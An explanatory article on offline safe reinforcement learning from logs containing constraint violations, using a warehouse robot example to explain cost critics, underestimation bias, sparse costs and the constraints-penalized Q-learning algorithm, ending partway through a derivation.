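# Offline safe reinforcement learning from datasets that contain constraint violations

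## What does it mean to learn a safe policy from unsafe records?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a sequence of decisions, guided by a numerical score of the results. The program usually learns by trial and error. Where errors could break machines or hurt people, engineers may prefer to start from records of how people or earlier controllers behaved. Offline safe reinforcement learning trains on such a fixed record, called an offline dataset or log, and aims for behaviour that scores well while keeping harm under a set limit. The log itself often contains harmful events. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) gives the example of high-speed collisions of self-driving cars.

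Suppose a warehouse has a year of records from a wheeled robot that carries parts from a store room to a workbench. The robot hit nothing on its slow runs, but on many of its fast runs it clipped a shelf or a pallet. The owner wants a robot that drives fast and hits nothing, and doesn't want to cause more crashes to get it.

### The decision problem

At each step the robot is in some state $s$, which describes its position, speed and distances to nearby obstacles. It takes an action $a$, which is a steering and throttle command, and moves to the next state $s'$. The robot picks its action using a policy $\pi$, which assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. The reward $r$ measures progress on the task, such as metres gained towards the bench. An episode is one run from start to finish.

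Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the quicker route scores higher. The discount factor also determines how far ahead outcomes carry much weight. With steps of a tenth of a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. This matters for safety because a crash three seconds away then counts for only about a fifth of its full weight.

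The cost $c$ is a nonnegative number, separate from the reward, that measures constraint violation at each step. For the robot, it could be 1 when the robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. With a separate cost, the owner only has to state a limit, whereas subtracting crashes from the reward would require deciding how many deliveries a crash is worth. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes the most widely used collection of logs in this field, which stores costs in a separate entry.

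States, actions, rewards and costs, together with the (usually unknown) probabilities of moving from one state to the next, make up a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, credit the framework to a 1999 work by Altman. For any policy it defines two totals:

$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

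The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for an average over the episodes that would occur if $\pi$ were in control. The task is then

$$\max_{\pi} R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le l,$$

where $l$ is the cost limit. Benchmarks often drop the discount when they report results and simply add up the cost of an episode, so a limit of 25 there means an average of at most 25 units of cost per episode.

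### Critics, and what "offline" forbids

To improve a policy, a program needs to know what an action leads to later on. The action-value function $Q_r(s,a)$ gives the expected discounted reward if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on; $Q_c(s,a)$ does the same for cost. Learned approximations of the two go by the names reward critic and cost critic. Training relies on the Bellman update, which replaces the long sum over the future by the present step plus the critic's own estimate for the next one:

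$$Q_r(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\big[Q_r(s',a')\big],$$
$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow c + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big].$$

Suppose the robot hits a shelf, the episode ends there, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The last action has a cost value of 1. The action before it had no immediate cost, but the update gives it $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, and the one before that gets 0.81. Repeated updates extend these values back to the moment when the robot entered the corner too fast. The update needs only single steps, each with its state, action, reward, cost and next state, and the steps can come from any run.

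The next action $a'$, however, comes from the policy under training, while the log came from a behaviour policy, the unknown policy or mixture of policies that drove the robot at the time. The two may choose different actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning this is tolerable. If the cost critic underestimates the danger of a full-speed turn, the robot tries the turn and crashes, and the new data corrects the critic. Xu and colleagues point out that offline learning lacks this correction because the program cannot add to the log. Errors on actions that the log covers poorly (extrapolation errors) therefore persist.

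The early tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes offline learning as answering "what if" questions, such as what would have happened if the robot had braked at a given point. It also notes that if the log contains no steps from a high-reward part of the state space, the learner may have no way to discover it. For example, if no run used the north aisle, the learner cannot tell from the log whether that aisle is faster.

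### Which violations count

Training on a log that contains collisions causes no new ones, and an unsafe intermediate policy does no harm as long as it isn't run on the robot. The safety requirement applies to the finished policy's cost, $C(\pi)$, which the safety of the log does not fully determine. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) used behaviour cloning, which is supervised imitation of the recorded actions, to compare policies trained on whole logs with policies trained only on the safe episodes. On Walker2d, a simulated walking task, the policy trained on the whole log had an average cost of 10 against a limit of 20. On PointButton2, a navigation task, the policy trained only on safe episodes had a cost of about 33 against a limit of 25. A policy trained on safe records can be unsafe because small imitation errors take the robot into situations that the recorded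 runs avoided.

The limit can also apply to either the average cost or the chance of any violation. If the owner allows an average of one contact per run, a policy with ninety-nine clean runs and one run of a hundred contacts passes. A stricter limit bounds the probability that an episode contains any violation. Wachi and colleagues relate the two by an inequality: the chance of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violations. An owner who holds the expected number of contacts per run to 0.01 therefore also holds the chance of any contact in a run to at most one per cent, and the actual chance may be lower.

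A hard constraint allows no violation at any step. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as $C(\pi) = 0$, which works because costs are never negative, so they cannot cancel out. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) calls strict satisfaction at every step impractical in stochastic environments, and notes that existing methods instead limit the expected cost of each step or aim for a high probability of no violation.

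For hard constraints, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines a state as feasible if some policy, starting there, can satisfy the constraint at every future step. A state can be infeasible even if its recorded cost is zero. For example, a robot moving at full speed half a metre from a shelf has not hit anything yet, but its state is infeasible if no command can prevent a collision.

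The choice of constraint also determines which episodes count as unsafe. A run that grazes one pallet is safe under a limit of 25 but unsafe under a hard constraint.

Some systems use a special kind of cost critic. In *Recovery RL* (2020), Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues record only whether a state violates the constraint, yes or no, and end the episode when it does. Their risk critic follows the update

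$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) \leftarrow c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big].$$

The factor $(1-c)$ stops the sum at the first violation. A correct risk critic therefore cannot exceed 1, whereas an ordinary cost critic may return 12 for a robot that is about to scrape along a wall for a dozen steps. One can read the risk critic's value as a discounted probability of future violation. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$, it is the probability that a violation ever occurs. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ below 1, it understates distant danger. For example, a ten per cent chance of a crash 20 steps ahead becomes less than four per cent when $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.95$. The scale from 0 to 1 makes it easy to set a threshold above which a second policy, the recovery policy, takes over.

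### Where unsafe episodes come from

Some violations are accidents, and others come from operators who put speed first. *OSIL* (2026), which learns safe behaviour without recorded rewards or costs, assumes a set of episodes of the second kind. These episodes, like the robot's fast runs, earn a high return and break the constraints by a large margin.

Unsafe records can also come from exploration. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) assembled two million steps, half from the stored experience of an algorithm in training and half from random actions, added to make the failures more varied. It then kept only the 100 steps before a violation, to focus the data on danger.

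Thananjeyan and colleagues instead caused violations deliberately. They placed simulated agents in various parts of a maze and steered them toward the nearest obstacle. In a task where a robot arm had to lift one block without toppling its neighbours, they guided the arm to the block and added random noise to the controls once it was close. Such data doesn't have to include good or even successful attempts at the task, because it is collected to show how violations happen. The dataset can also be small. On the block task, their method still performed well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000.

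Liu and colleagues built the standard benchmark logs by training policies under a range of cost limits, pooling the episodes and removing some of those that were nearly alike in reward and cost. The logs contain more than 75,000 episodes across 38 tasks, and most of the evidence in this field rests on them. They come from algorithms that were each trained to stay within some cost limit, so a warehouse's crash records may look rather different. Like the robot's log, though, the benchmark includes episodes with high reward and high cost, which Liu and colleagues call "tempting but risky".

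### Why not delete the unsafe runs?

Deleting unsafe runs from the log has two drawbacks. The first is that it also discards behavior that earned high reward. Suppose a fast run crosses an open hall in ten seconds, enters the corner at full speed and hits a shelf. Only the last moments were a mistake, but deletion removes the good ten seconds too. Xu and colleagues object to deletion for this reason, as does *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Both prefer to "stitch" runs together, taking the hall from the fast run and the corner from a slow one. Critics make this possible in principle, because the Bellman update connects steps from different runs wherever those runs pass through similar states. But speed is part of the state, so the log must also contain steps in which the robot brakes before the corner, to link the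 fast run to the slow one.

How much reward is lost by deleting the unsafe episodes depends on the task. In the navigation task PointGoal1, Haroon and Fleming found that cloning only the safe episodes cut the cost from 36.9 to 12.6, under the limit of 25, but also cut the reward from 17.5 to 10.4. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with a speed restriction, the cost fell from 175 to 6 and the reward barely changed, from 2,876 to 2,871. When the safe runs already perform well, deletion loses little reward and is hard to beat. The warehouse robot's safe runs are slow, so deletion would lose more.

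Removing the unsafe records also removes the information about where the danger lies. If every step with a collision is removed, every remaining cost is zero, and a cost critic that returns zero everywhere satisfies the Bellman update. That critic assigns the full-speed turn the same cost as the careful one. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed all unsafe data from the logs of 17 simulated tasks, then trained plain cloning and three published methods that use learned cost values to steer the policy. LSPC produced safe policies on two tasks, CAPS on one, and FISOR and plain cloning on none, even though a policy counted as safe if its average cost was at most 10 per episode.

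Xue and colleagues attribute the failures to states that are safe but infeasible. In their example, a supervisor halts a robot just before it would collide. The record ends without a violation, so the approach at speed looks like good driving. In a case study on one further task, a robot had to circle without crossing two boundaries. FISOR often crossed them when trained on safe data alone, but when its training data included many unsafe samples, it performed about as well as a policy that committed no violations. This comparison is more informative because the method stayed the same and only the data changed.

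These results seem to conflict with those of Haroon and Fleming, whose clones of safe episodes met the limit on 12 of 15 tasks, but the two groups deleted different data. Haroon and Fleming kept whole episodes that stayed within limits of 20 or 25, including those with minor violations, and judged the policies by the same looser limits. When they cloned short safe segments instead, the policies were safe on only 2 of the 15 tasks. A segment without a collision may end one second before a crash, and imitation can't distinguish it from a harmless one. Stitching therefore requires an estimate of what each fast segment leads to. No episode in the robot's log contains the whole combined run, so only a critic can estimate its cost.

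## Why do cost estimates go wrong when they are learned from a log?

Any critic that estimates the cost of the robot's combined run will make errors. Training then searches for a policy that scores well under the critic, and this search tends to find the actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

### One wrong estimate

Suppose the robot comes to a corner and the cost limit is 10. The log contains only action A, a slow turn with a true future cost of 8, and action B, a faster turn with a true future cost of 14. Action C, a turn at full throttle, never occurs in the log. It earns the most reward and has a true future cost of 20, but the cost critic returns 5.

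The critic is a neural network trained to match the targets for the recorded actions. Training can reduce the error in a bad value for A or B, but it gets no error signal for C because no recorded step includes C. The network still returns a value for C, which depends on how it extrapolates from other actions. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes such values as sometimes arbitrary. Small logs make the problem worse because they leave more actions uncovered and make networks more prone to extrapolation errors.

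The policy selects for high reward at an estimated cost below 10. C meets both criteria, so the policy chooses it, but its real cost is twice the limit. If the critic had instead estimated C's cost at 35, an equally large error, the policy would not have chosen C and the error would not have caused a violation.

This selection causes trouble even when the critic is right on average. Take ten unlogged actions that all have a true cost of 12, and let the critic be off by 4 on each, upward or downward with equal chance. The estimates are then 8 or 16. The chance that at least one of them is 8 is 1,023 in 1,024, and the policy needs only one. (This assumes independent errors. Networks tend to make similar errors on similar actions, so the real odds are lower.) In general, if $\epsilon_a$ is an error that averages zero for each action,

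$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\Big[\min_{a}\big(Q_c(s,a)+\epsilon_a\big)\Big] \le \min_{a} Q_c(s,a).$$

The lowest cost estimate is, on average, at or below the lowest true cost. Reward estimates err in the opposite direction, so the highest one is, on average, at or above the highest true reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximisation favours actions whose reward is overestimated, and that the Bellman update then passes the error on to other estimates.

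One step before the corner, the robot is still in the hall. The step costs 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so the update gives the hall action a cost of $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$. If the policy then takes C, the true cost is $1 + 0.9 \times 20 = 19$. The estimate is wrong even if the log contains this hall action hundreds of times, because the error comes from the corner. One step earlier, again with a step cost of 1, the estimate is about 6 and the true cost about 18. With a correct value for C, the policy would have chosen A, and the hall action just before the corner would have had a cost of 8.2, within the limit.

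*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* deals with this build-up of bias by training its cost critic without evaluating unlogged actions. Its recovery policy still has to consider them, because in some states every logged action leads to a violation, and an unlogged action that may be safe is the better choice.

Now suppose the critic instead overestimates A's cost at 12. The program then rules out the only safe way round the corner. If the critic still estimates C at 5, C is the only action left. If it correctly estimates C at 20, every action is ruled out, and the result depends on the program's fallback rule. A program that falls back on the action with the lowest estimate would still take A.

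Cost estimates that are too high more often reduce reward than safety. Xu and colleagues saw this in their algorithm, CPQ, which deliberately raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions. It sometimes mistook familiar actions for unfamiliar ones and raised their estimates too, which left the policy's cost well below the limit. High estimates also spread less. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that the policy avoids actions with high estimated costs, so those estimates seldom enter the updates for earlier steps.

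### Why cost is less forgiving than reward

A reward critic can be far off and still useful. If the true rewards of three actions are 50, 40 and 30 and the critic returns 100, 80 and 60, the policy makes the same choice. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with cost, where the estimate is compared with a fixed limit. An error in the cost estimate matters when it moves the estimate across that limit. Action B has a true cost of 14, which is over the limit. An estimate of 20 still rules it out, but an estimate of 9 wrongly allows it. For action A, with a true cost of 8, an overestimate of 3 is enough to rule it out.

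Many algorithms use a Lagrange multiplier instead of filtering actions one by one. Training multiplies the cost by this adjustable weight and subtracts the result from the reward. The multiplier rises while the policy's estimated cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. With a limit of 10, a true cost of 9.5 and an estimate of 10.5, the multiplier rises although the policy is already safe. The reverse error makes it fall while the policy breaks the limit. Wu and colleagues note that for a policy that doesn't change, the best multiplier is infinite if the estimate exceeds the limit and zero if it doesn't, so a slight error can switch it from one to the other. In practice the policy does respond to the multiplier, so a constant error of one unit acts much like a limit set one unit too high or too low, which is tolerable. Errors that vary from action to action are worse, because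 the policy can move towards actions whose costs are underestimated.

*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) makes the same contrast for offline learning: errors in the reward critic are harmless as long as it still ranks the actions correctly, while a cost critic that underestimates costs may produce an unsafe policy. But the scale of the reward also matters when training subtracts a weighted cost from it. A critic that doubles every reward halves the relative weight of a collision, even though it ranks the actions perfectly.

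### The lower of two critics

A common precaution in reinforcement learning is to train two critics and use the lower of their estimates. This is cautious for reward, where the dangerous error is an estimate that is too high. For cost, the dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, so the same rule makes unsafe actions more likely to be accepted. If two cost critics estimate the cost of action C at 5 and 13, and the limit lies between those values, using the lower estimate would allow C even though the higher one would rule it out.

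The Bellman update makes this worse by repeating it. Suppose that taking the lower value reduces the estimate of the next step's cost by just 1 on average. The shortfall at the current step is then 0.9, the step before inherits that and adds its own, and over a long episode the total approaches

$$0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots = 9.$$

With a limit of 10, that is nearly the whole allowance. At a discount factor of 0.99 the sum approaches 99, although a shortfall can't exceed the true cost if the critic's estimates stay at or above zero.

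Xu and colleagues therefore take the lower of two critics' estimates for reward only, because doing the same for cost would tend to underestimate it. Hu and colleagues (2026) take the lower estimate for both reward and cost, to counter overestimation, and still report strong benchmark results. One plausible reason is that they also train the policy to imitate recorded actions, which leaves it less room to exploit low cost estimates for other actions.

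Wu and colleagues go the other way. They train several cost critics on the same data from different starting weights, and use

$$Q_c^{\text{UCB}}(s,a) = \text{mean}_i\, Q_c^i(s,a) + k \cdot \text{std}_i\, Q_c^i(s,a),$$

where the second term grows with the disagreement among the critics. (UCB stands for upper confidence bound.) For estimates of 5 and 13 the mean is 9 and the standard deviation 4. With $k = 0.5$, the value they used on most tasks, the result is 11, and C is out. The price is the one already seen with action A. *Don't Trade Off Safety* uses a similar bound and acknowledges that it narrows the set of policies that count as safe.

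### How large the errors are

To measure a cost critic's error, one can run the policy many times, average the discounted costs, and compare the average with the critic's estimate. Wu and colleagues did this with 100 episodes per check for SAC-Lag, a standard algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier. On the two tasks they show, the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy did poorly at staying within the limit. Gao and colleagues used 1,000 episodes for two other algorithms, Constrained Policy Optimization and PID Lagrangian, and found consistent and significant underestimation across several environments.

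Wu and colleagues' experiments with $k$ suggest that low cost estimates contribute to violations rather than merely occurring alongside them. Setting $k = 0$, which removes the allowance for disagreement and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged, markedly increased violations. On two navigation tasks, PointButton2 and CarButton1, the policy never settled within the limit. Raising $k$ generally lowered the cost, but setting it too high limited the reward.

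All these measurements come from online training, where new data can correct the critic. A fixed log provides no new data, so the errors will probably be in the same direction and may be larger. We can't tell from the online figures how much larger they would be.

### When almost every step costs nothing

The errors described so far involve actions missing from the log. A critic can also fail to detect danger that is in the log if the recorded costs are sparse.

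Suppose the log holds 1,000 runs of 200 steps each, and 100 of the runs end in a single collision with a cost of 1. A critic that returns zero everywhere misses its training target on only 100 of the 200,000 steps, so its mean squared error is 0.0005. Once training corrects the estimates at the collision steps, the step before each collision gets a target of 0.9, assuming a discount factor of 0.9 and a policy that would repeat the recorded action. The critic still returns zero there, but the mean squared error is now only 0.0004. Training spreads the collision cost back one step at a time, and the average error stays small throughout, even while the estimates for earlier steps in those runs are still zero.

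Training also uses small random batches of steps. With 256 steps per batch, only about one batch in eight contains a collision.

Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a critic in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*. They generated 5,000 episodes of simulated highway driving. An automatic monitor ended each episode as soon as the car came within 0.2 units of another vehicle, and gave that last step a cost of 1 and every other step a cost of zero. The researchers then plotted the trained critic's estimates as a heat map of the road. The estimated cost was concentrated at the point of violation and was near zero elsewhere, even where the car was already dangerously close to other traffic, so a driver relying on the map would be warned too late to brake.

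Their remedy spreads the single cost over the steps that led up to it. They train a second network to predict, from the first part of an episode, whether the episode will end in a violation. Each step's cost is the change in that prediction. If the prediction for the warehouse robot rises from 0.1 to 0.6 as it enters the corner at speed, that step gets a cost of 0.5. A correction at the last step makes the episode's costs add up to the original total, so the ranking of policies by total cost stays the same even if the predictions are poor. Spreading the cost gives the critic more to learn from. On the new heat map, the estimated cost rose gradually as the car approached traffic.

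Gelo and colleagues report violation rates about five times lower on highway driving and a robot-arm task, with no statistically significant loss of reward. The test for highway driving compared only five training runs per method, so it could easily have missed a moderate loss. The critic trained on the sparse costs was also more sensitive to bad labels, since each unsafe episode has only one cost and a single wrong label removes all of the episode's information about danger. The researchers simulated bad labels by shifting the stopping point by up to 15 steps or by flipping the labels of a fifth of the episodes.

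However, the second network learns associations, which Gelo and colleagues acknowledge may not be causal. If all the robot's fast runs started from the west door, the network might assign the cost to the door rather than to the speed.

Sparse costs can also make using several critics a weaker precaution. On PointButton2, Wu and colleagues' raised estimate was still not above the true cost early in training, which they attribute to the task's sparse costs. The formula may explain this, because when all the critics return nearly zero, they hardly disagree, and the added margin is nearly zero too.

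### A limit on the total and a critic that discounts

Even a perfectly accurate critic can misjudge whether a policy meets the cost limit if it estimates a different quantity from the one being limited. In the benchmark of Liu and colleagues, the limit applies to the undiscounted sum of an episode's costs, but critics usually estimate a discounted sum.

Take a limit of 20 contacts over an episode of 200 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the cost is spread evenly, at 0.1 per step, the discounted total is

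$$0.1 \times \frac{1-0.99^{200}}{1-0.99} \approx 8.7.$$

An engineer might therefore give the critic a limit of 8.7. The conversion is right for evenly spread costs and can be badly wrong for others:

| Contacts in the episode | Discounted total | Within the real limit of 20? | Within the converted limit of 8.7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, spread evenly | 8.7 | yes | yes |
| 20, in the first 20 steps | 18.2 | yes | no |
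| 20, in the last 20 steps | 3.0 | yes | yes |
| 49, in the last 49 steps | 8.5 | no | yes |

If the aisles are crowded near the workbench, where the robot's runs end, the converted limit would allow more than twice the permitted number of contacts. Leaving the critic's limit at 20 would allow even more, since 90 contacts in the last 90 steps have a discounted total of 19.7.

These totals are discounted from the start of the episode. At step 180, the critic's estimate is discounted from that step instead, so it returns 18.2 for the twenty contacts just ahead. A program that checks the estimate at every step would detect them then, perhaps too late to avoid them. The program would also need to keep a tally of past contacts, because the critic estimates only future ones. A robot that has already made 15 contacts can make only 5 more within the limit, so comparing the estimate with the full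 limit would allow too many.

Xu and colleagues defined their limit on discounted cost, so their own experiments don't have this mismatch. It appears when others run the same algorithm under a limit on total undiscounted cost.

Training the critic without a discount is the obvious fix, but it did not help CPQ in the tests reported in *SaFormer*. *SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested CPQ with and without a discount on three logs of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose cost is the torque at its joints. Torque accrues at every step, so the results are not due to sparse costs. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 400, CPQ's costs were 401, 410 and 394. Without a discount, they were 4,548 against a limit of 4,490, and 4,408 and 4,370 against a limit of 4,300. These excesses of one to three per cent matter because policies in this task differ little in cost. On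 the first log, a comparison model trained with no limit had a cost of 4,532, slightly lower than CPQ's without a discount. With the discount, CPQ reduced the cost on that log to 401, from the comparison model's 442.

Zhang and colleagues blame the instability of Q-learning without a discount. This instability can arise because the Bellman update passes errors back to earlier states. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 15 at the corner shrinks to 5.5 by the time it reaches a state 100 steps earlier. Without a discount, it reaches that state at full size, along with every other error on the way.

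In *C2IQL*, Liu, Li and Zhang (2025) keep the discounted critic and train an additional model to recover the undiscounted total from its values. They report higher rewards than earlier methods while meeting a range of cost limits. But the discounted value alone can't determine the total, because nine contacts at the start of the episode and 49 at the end both have a discounted value of roughly 8.6. The additional model has to rely on when costs tend to occur in the log, and a new policy may change that timing.

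## How does constraints-penalized Q-learning work?

Constraints-penalized Q-learning (CPQ) deliberately raises the estimated cost of actions that are not in the dataset, because underestimating cost can make the policy unsafe, while overestimating it mostly reduces reward.

Xu and colleagues designed constraints-penalized Q-learning (CPQ) as an alternative to a simpler method, which trains a cost critic and penalises the policy for departing from the behaviour policy. These two parts can conflict when the log mixes safe and unsafe driving. Suppose half the recorded runs take the corner by slow turn A, with a future cost of 8, and half by faster turn B, with a cost of 14. A policy that matches this mixture has an expected cost of 11, over the limit of 10. To meet the limit, the policy must choose A at least two-thirds of the time, but the penalty discourages it from departing from the even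 split. A policy can avoid unlogged actions without copying the proportions of the logged ones, so CPQ drops this penalty and treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. A single cost limit then excludes both unsafe and unfamiliar actions.

### Raising the cost of unfamiliar actions

CPQ trains its cost critic to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{B}}\Big[\big(Q_c(s,a)-\mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q_c(s,a)\big)^2\Big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B},\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big].$$

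Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the log and $\mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q_c$ is the usual Bellman target, the current cost plus the discounted cost estimate for the next step. The first term is the ordinary training error. In the second term, $\nu$ is a distribution that produces unfamiliar actions. This term is subtracted, so raising the critic's cost estimates for those actions lowers the loss. The weight $\alpha$ controls the strength of this effect.

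Conservative Q-learning (CQL), an earlier offline algorithm without costs, makes a similar adjustment to the reward critic, lowering its estimates for the policy's actions and raising those for recorded actions. Xu and colleagues decided against doing the reverse for costs, because it would raise the estimated cost of every action the policy chooses, including familiar actions that are safe. CPQ therefore needs a way to detect unfamiliar actions.

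Its detector is a conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that the program trains on the log before it trains the critics. The encoder takes a state and an action and returns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which describe a bell curve over a short numerical code. The decoder takes the state and a code drawn from that curve and tries to reproduce the action. Training favours accurate reproduction, but also penalises curves that differ from the standard one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a code of one number, the difference (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

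$$D_{\text{KL}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\big).$$

CPQ flags an action when this value reaches a threshold $d$. Training pulls only the curves of recorded actions towards the standard one, so a large value suggests that the action is unfamiliar. With $d=1$, for example, CPQ flags an action with $\mu=3$ and $\sigma=0.5$, which has a divergence of 4.8, but not one with $\mu=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.8$, which has a divergence of 0.17.

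The test can flag recorded actions and miss unlogged ones. A recorded action that the encoder maps to a narrow distribution, with $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=0.1$, has a divergence of 1.8, so the same threshold flags it too. And because the encoder is a network that extrapolates, an unlogged action may get a code with a low divergence. Xu and colleagues describe $d$ as the only setting that needs tuning. An engineer can estimate the false alarm rate by running the detector on recorded actions held back from training, but can't estimate the miss rate this way because the log contains no unlogged actions.

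At each training step, the program draws several actions from the current policy in each sampled state and runs them through the encoder. It then raises the average estimated cost of the flagged actions. If none are flagged, the cost critic trains as usual. The program also adjusts $\alpha$ automatically, increasing it as long as the flagged actions' average estimate is below a target $l_c$. Xu and colleagues set $l_c=1.5\,l$ on all tasks, so a limit of 10 gives a target of 15. The target has to exceed the limit so that flagged actions fail the later check, but some can still pass because the target applies to their average. For example, two flagged actions with estimates of 24 and 8 average 16, so $\alpha$ stops rising while the second action is still within the limit.

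The penalty also applies only to actions that the policy currently proposes. Once the policy avoids an unfamiliar action, that action no longer appears in the samples, and nothing keeps its estimated cost high. Later changes to the network may lower the estimate below the limit, and the policy may then return to the action until the penalty raises the estimate again.

### From cost estimates to a policy

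The penalty distorts the cost critic's values. Xu and colleagues note that the inflated costs of unfamiliar actions are likely to carry over to similar recorded actions. In preliminary experiments, they used this critic with a Lagrange multiplier, but the combination did not work well. The Lagrange multiplier method depends on the size of each cost estimate, whereas CPQ uses the estimates only to check whether an action meets the cost limit.

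The reward critic's target becomes

$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(Q_c(s',a')\le l\big)\,Q_r(s',a')\Big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Take a limit of 10, a present reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a next action whose estimated future reward is 20. If the next action's estimated cost is 8, the target is $1+0.9\times20=19$. If its estimated cost is 15, the indicator removes the future reward and the target is 1. For a policy that chooses each of two such actions half the time, one passing and one failing, the target is $1+0.9\times0.5\times20=10$.

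The effect extends to earlier steps. If the preceding step also has a reward of 1, its target is 18.1 in the first case and 1.9 in the second. The reward critic thus assigns low values to actions that lead to states where the policy would choose an action with too high a cost.

The third step trains the policy itself to maximise the same product, averaged over recorded states:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B},\,a\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(Q_c(s,a)\le l\big)\,Q_r(s,a)\Big].$$

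Suppose that at the robot's corner, the estimated future reward is 12 for A, 15 for B and 20 for C, the unlogged full-throttle turn. Without the penalty, C has an estimated cost of 5 and would have the highest product. If the penalty raises C's cost to 15, the products for B and C are both zero because their costs, 14 and 15, exceed the limit. A then has the highest product, at 12.

A value of zero penalizes an action only if the other actions have positive values. Xu and colleagues assume non-negative rewards. Suppose the robot instead receives −1 for every step until it reaches the bench, so that a safe action has an estimated future reward of −8. An action that fails the cost check has a product of zero, which is higher, so the policy would prefer it. Adding a constant to every reward fixes this if all episodes have the same length. But if episodes end when the robot reaches the bench,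 the constant changes the task. Adding 1 to each reward in this example would make them all zero, so a fast run would earn no more than a slow one.

CPQ also applies the limit $l$ to the estimated future cost in every recorded state, while the original problem limits only the average cost from the start of an episode. Suppose the robot averages a cost of 6 per run, but in one run out of a hundred it meets a blocked aisle from which every route costs at least 15. The policy is within the limit of 10, yet every action in the blocked aisle fails the check. All the products there are zero, so the policy step doesn't favor a route that costs 15 over one that costs 40. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar make the set of allowed actions depend on a budget that can change at each step, rather than on a single fixed limit.

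### What the theorems establish

Xu and colleagues give two theorems in support of CPQ. The first concerns the cost penalty and treats the critic as a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the result of one round of training:

$$\hat Q_c^{k+1}(s,a)=\mathcal{T}^{\pi}\hat Q_c^{k}(s,a)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\frac{\nu(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)},$$

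where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy as it appears in the log. The rarer an action is in the log, the larger its penalty. The formula requires every penalised action to have some probability in the log, which the theorem assumes. For an action that the log lacks entirely, the denominator is zero, and the loss keeps falling as the estimate grows without end. With continuous controls, though, almost none of the policy's commands match a recorded one exactly. In practice CPQ depends on the network's smoothness and the automatic adjustment of $\alpha$, and the theorem covers neither.

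Repeating the update until the values settle gives

$$\hat Q_c=Q_c+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,(I-\gamma P^{\pi})^{-1}\,\frac{\nu}{\pi_\beta}.$$

Here $Q_c$ is the true cost value, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $P^{\pi}$ contains the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next under the policy. To find how large $\alpha$ must be, Xu and colleagues multiply by $I-\gamma P^{\pi}$ and justify the step by stating that this matrix has no negative entries. That is wrong, since its off-diagonal entries are transition probabilities multiplied by $-\gamma$. The statement is true of the inverse,

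$$(I-\gamma P^{\pi})^{-1}=I+\gamma P^{\pi}+\gamma^2(P^{\pi})^2+\dots,$$

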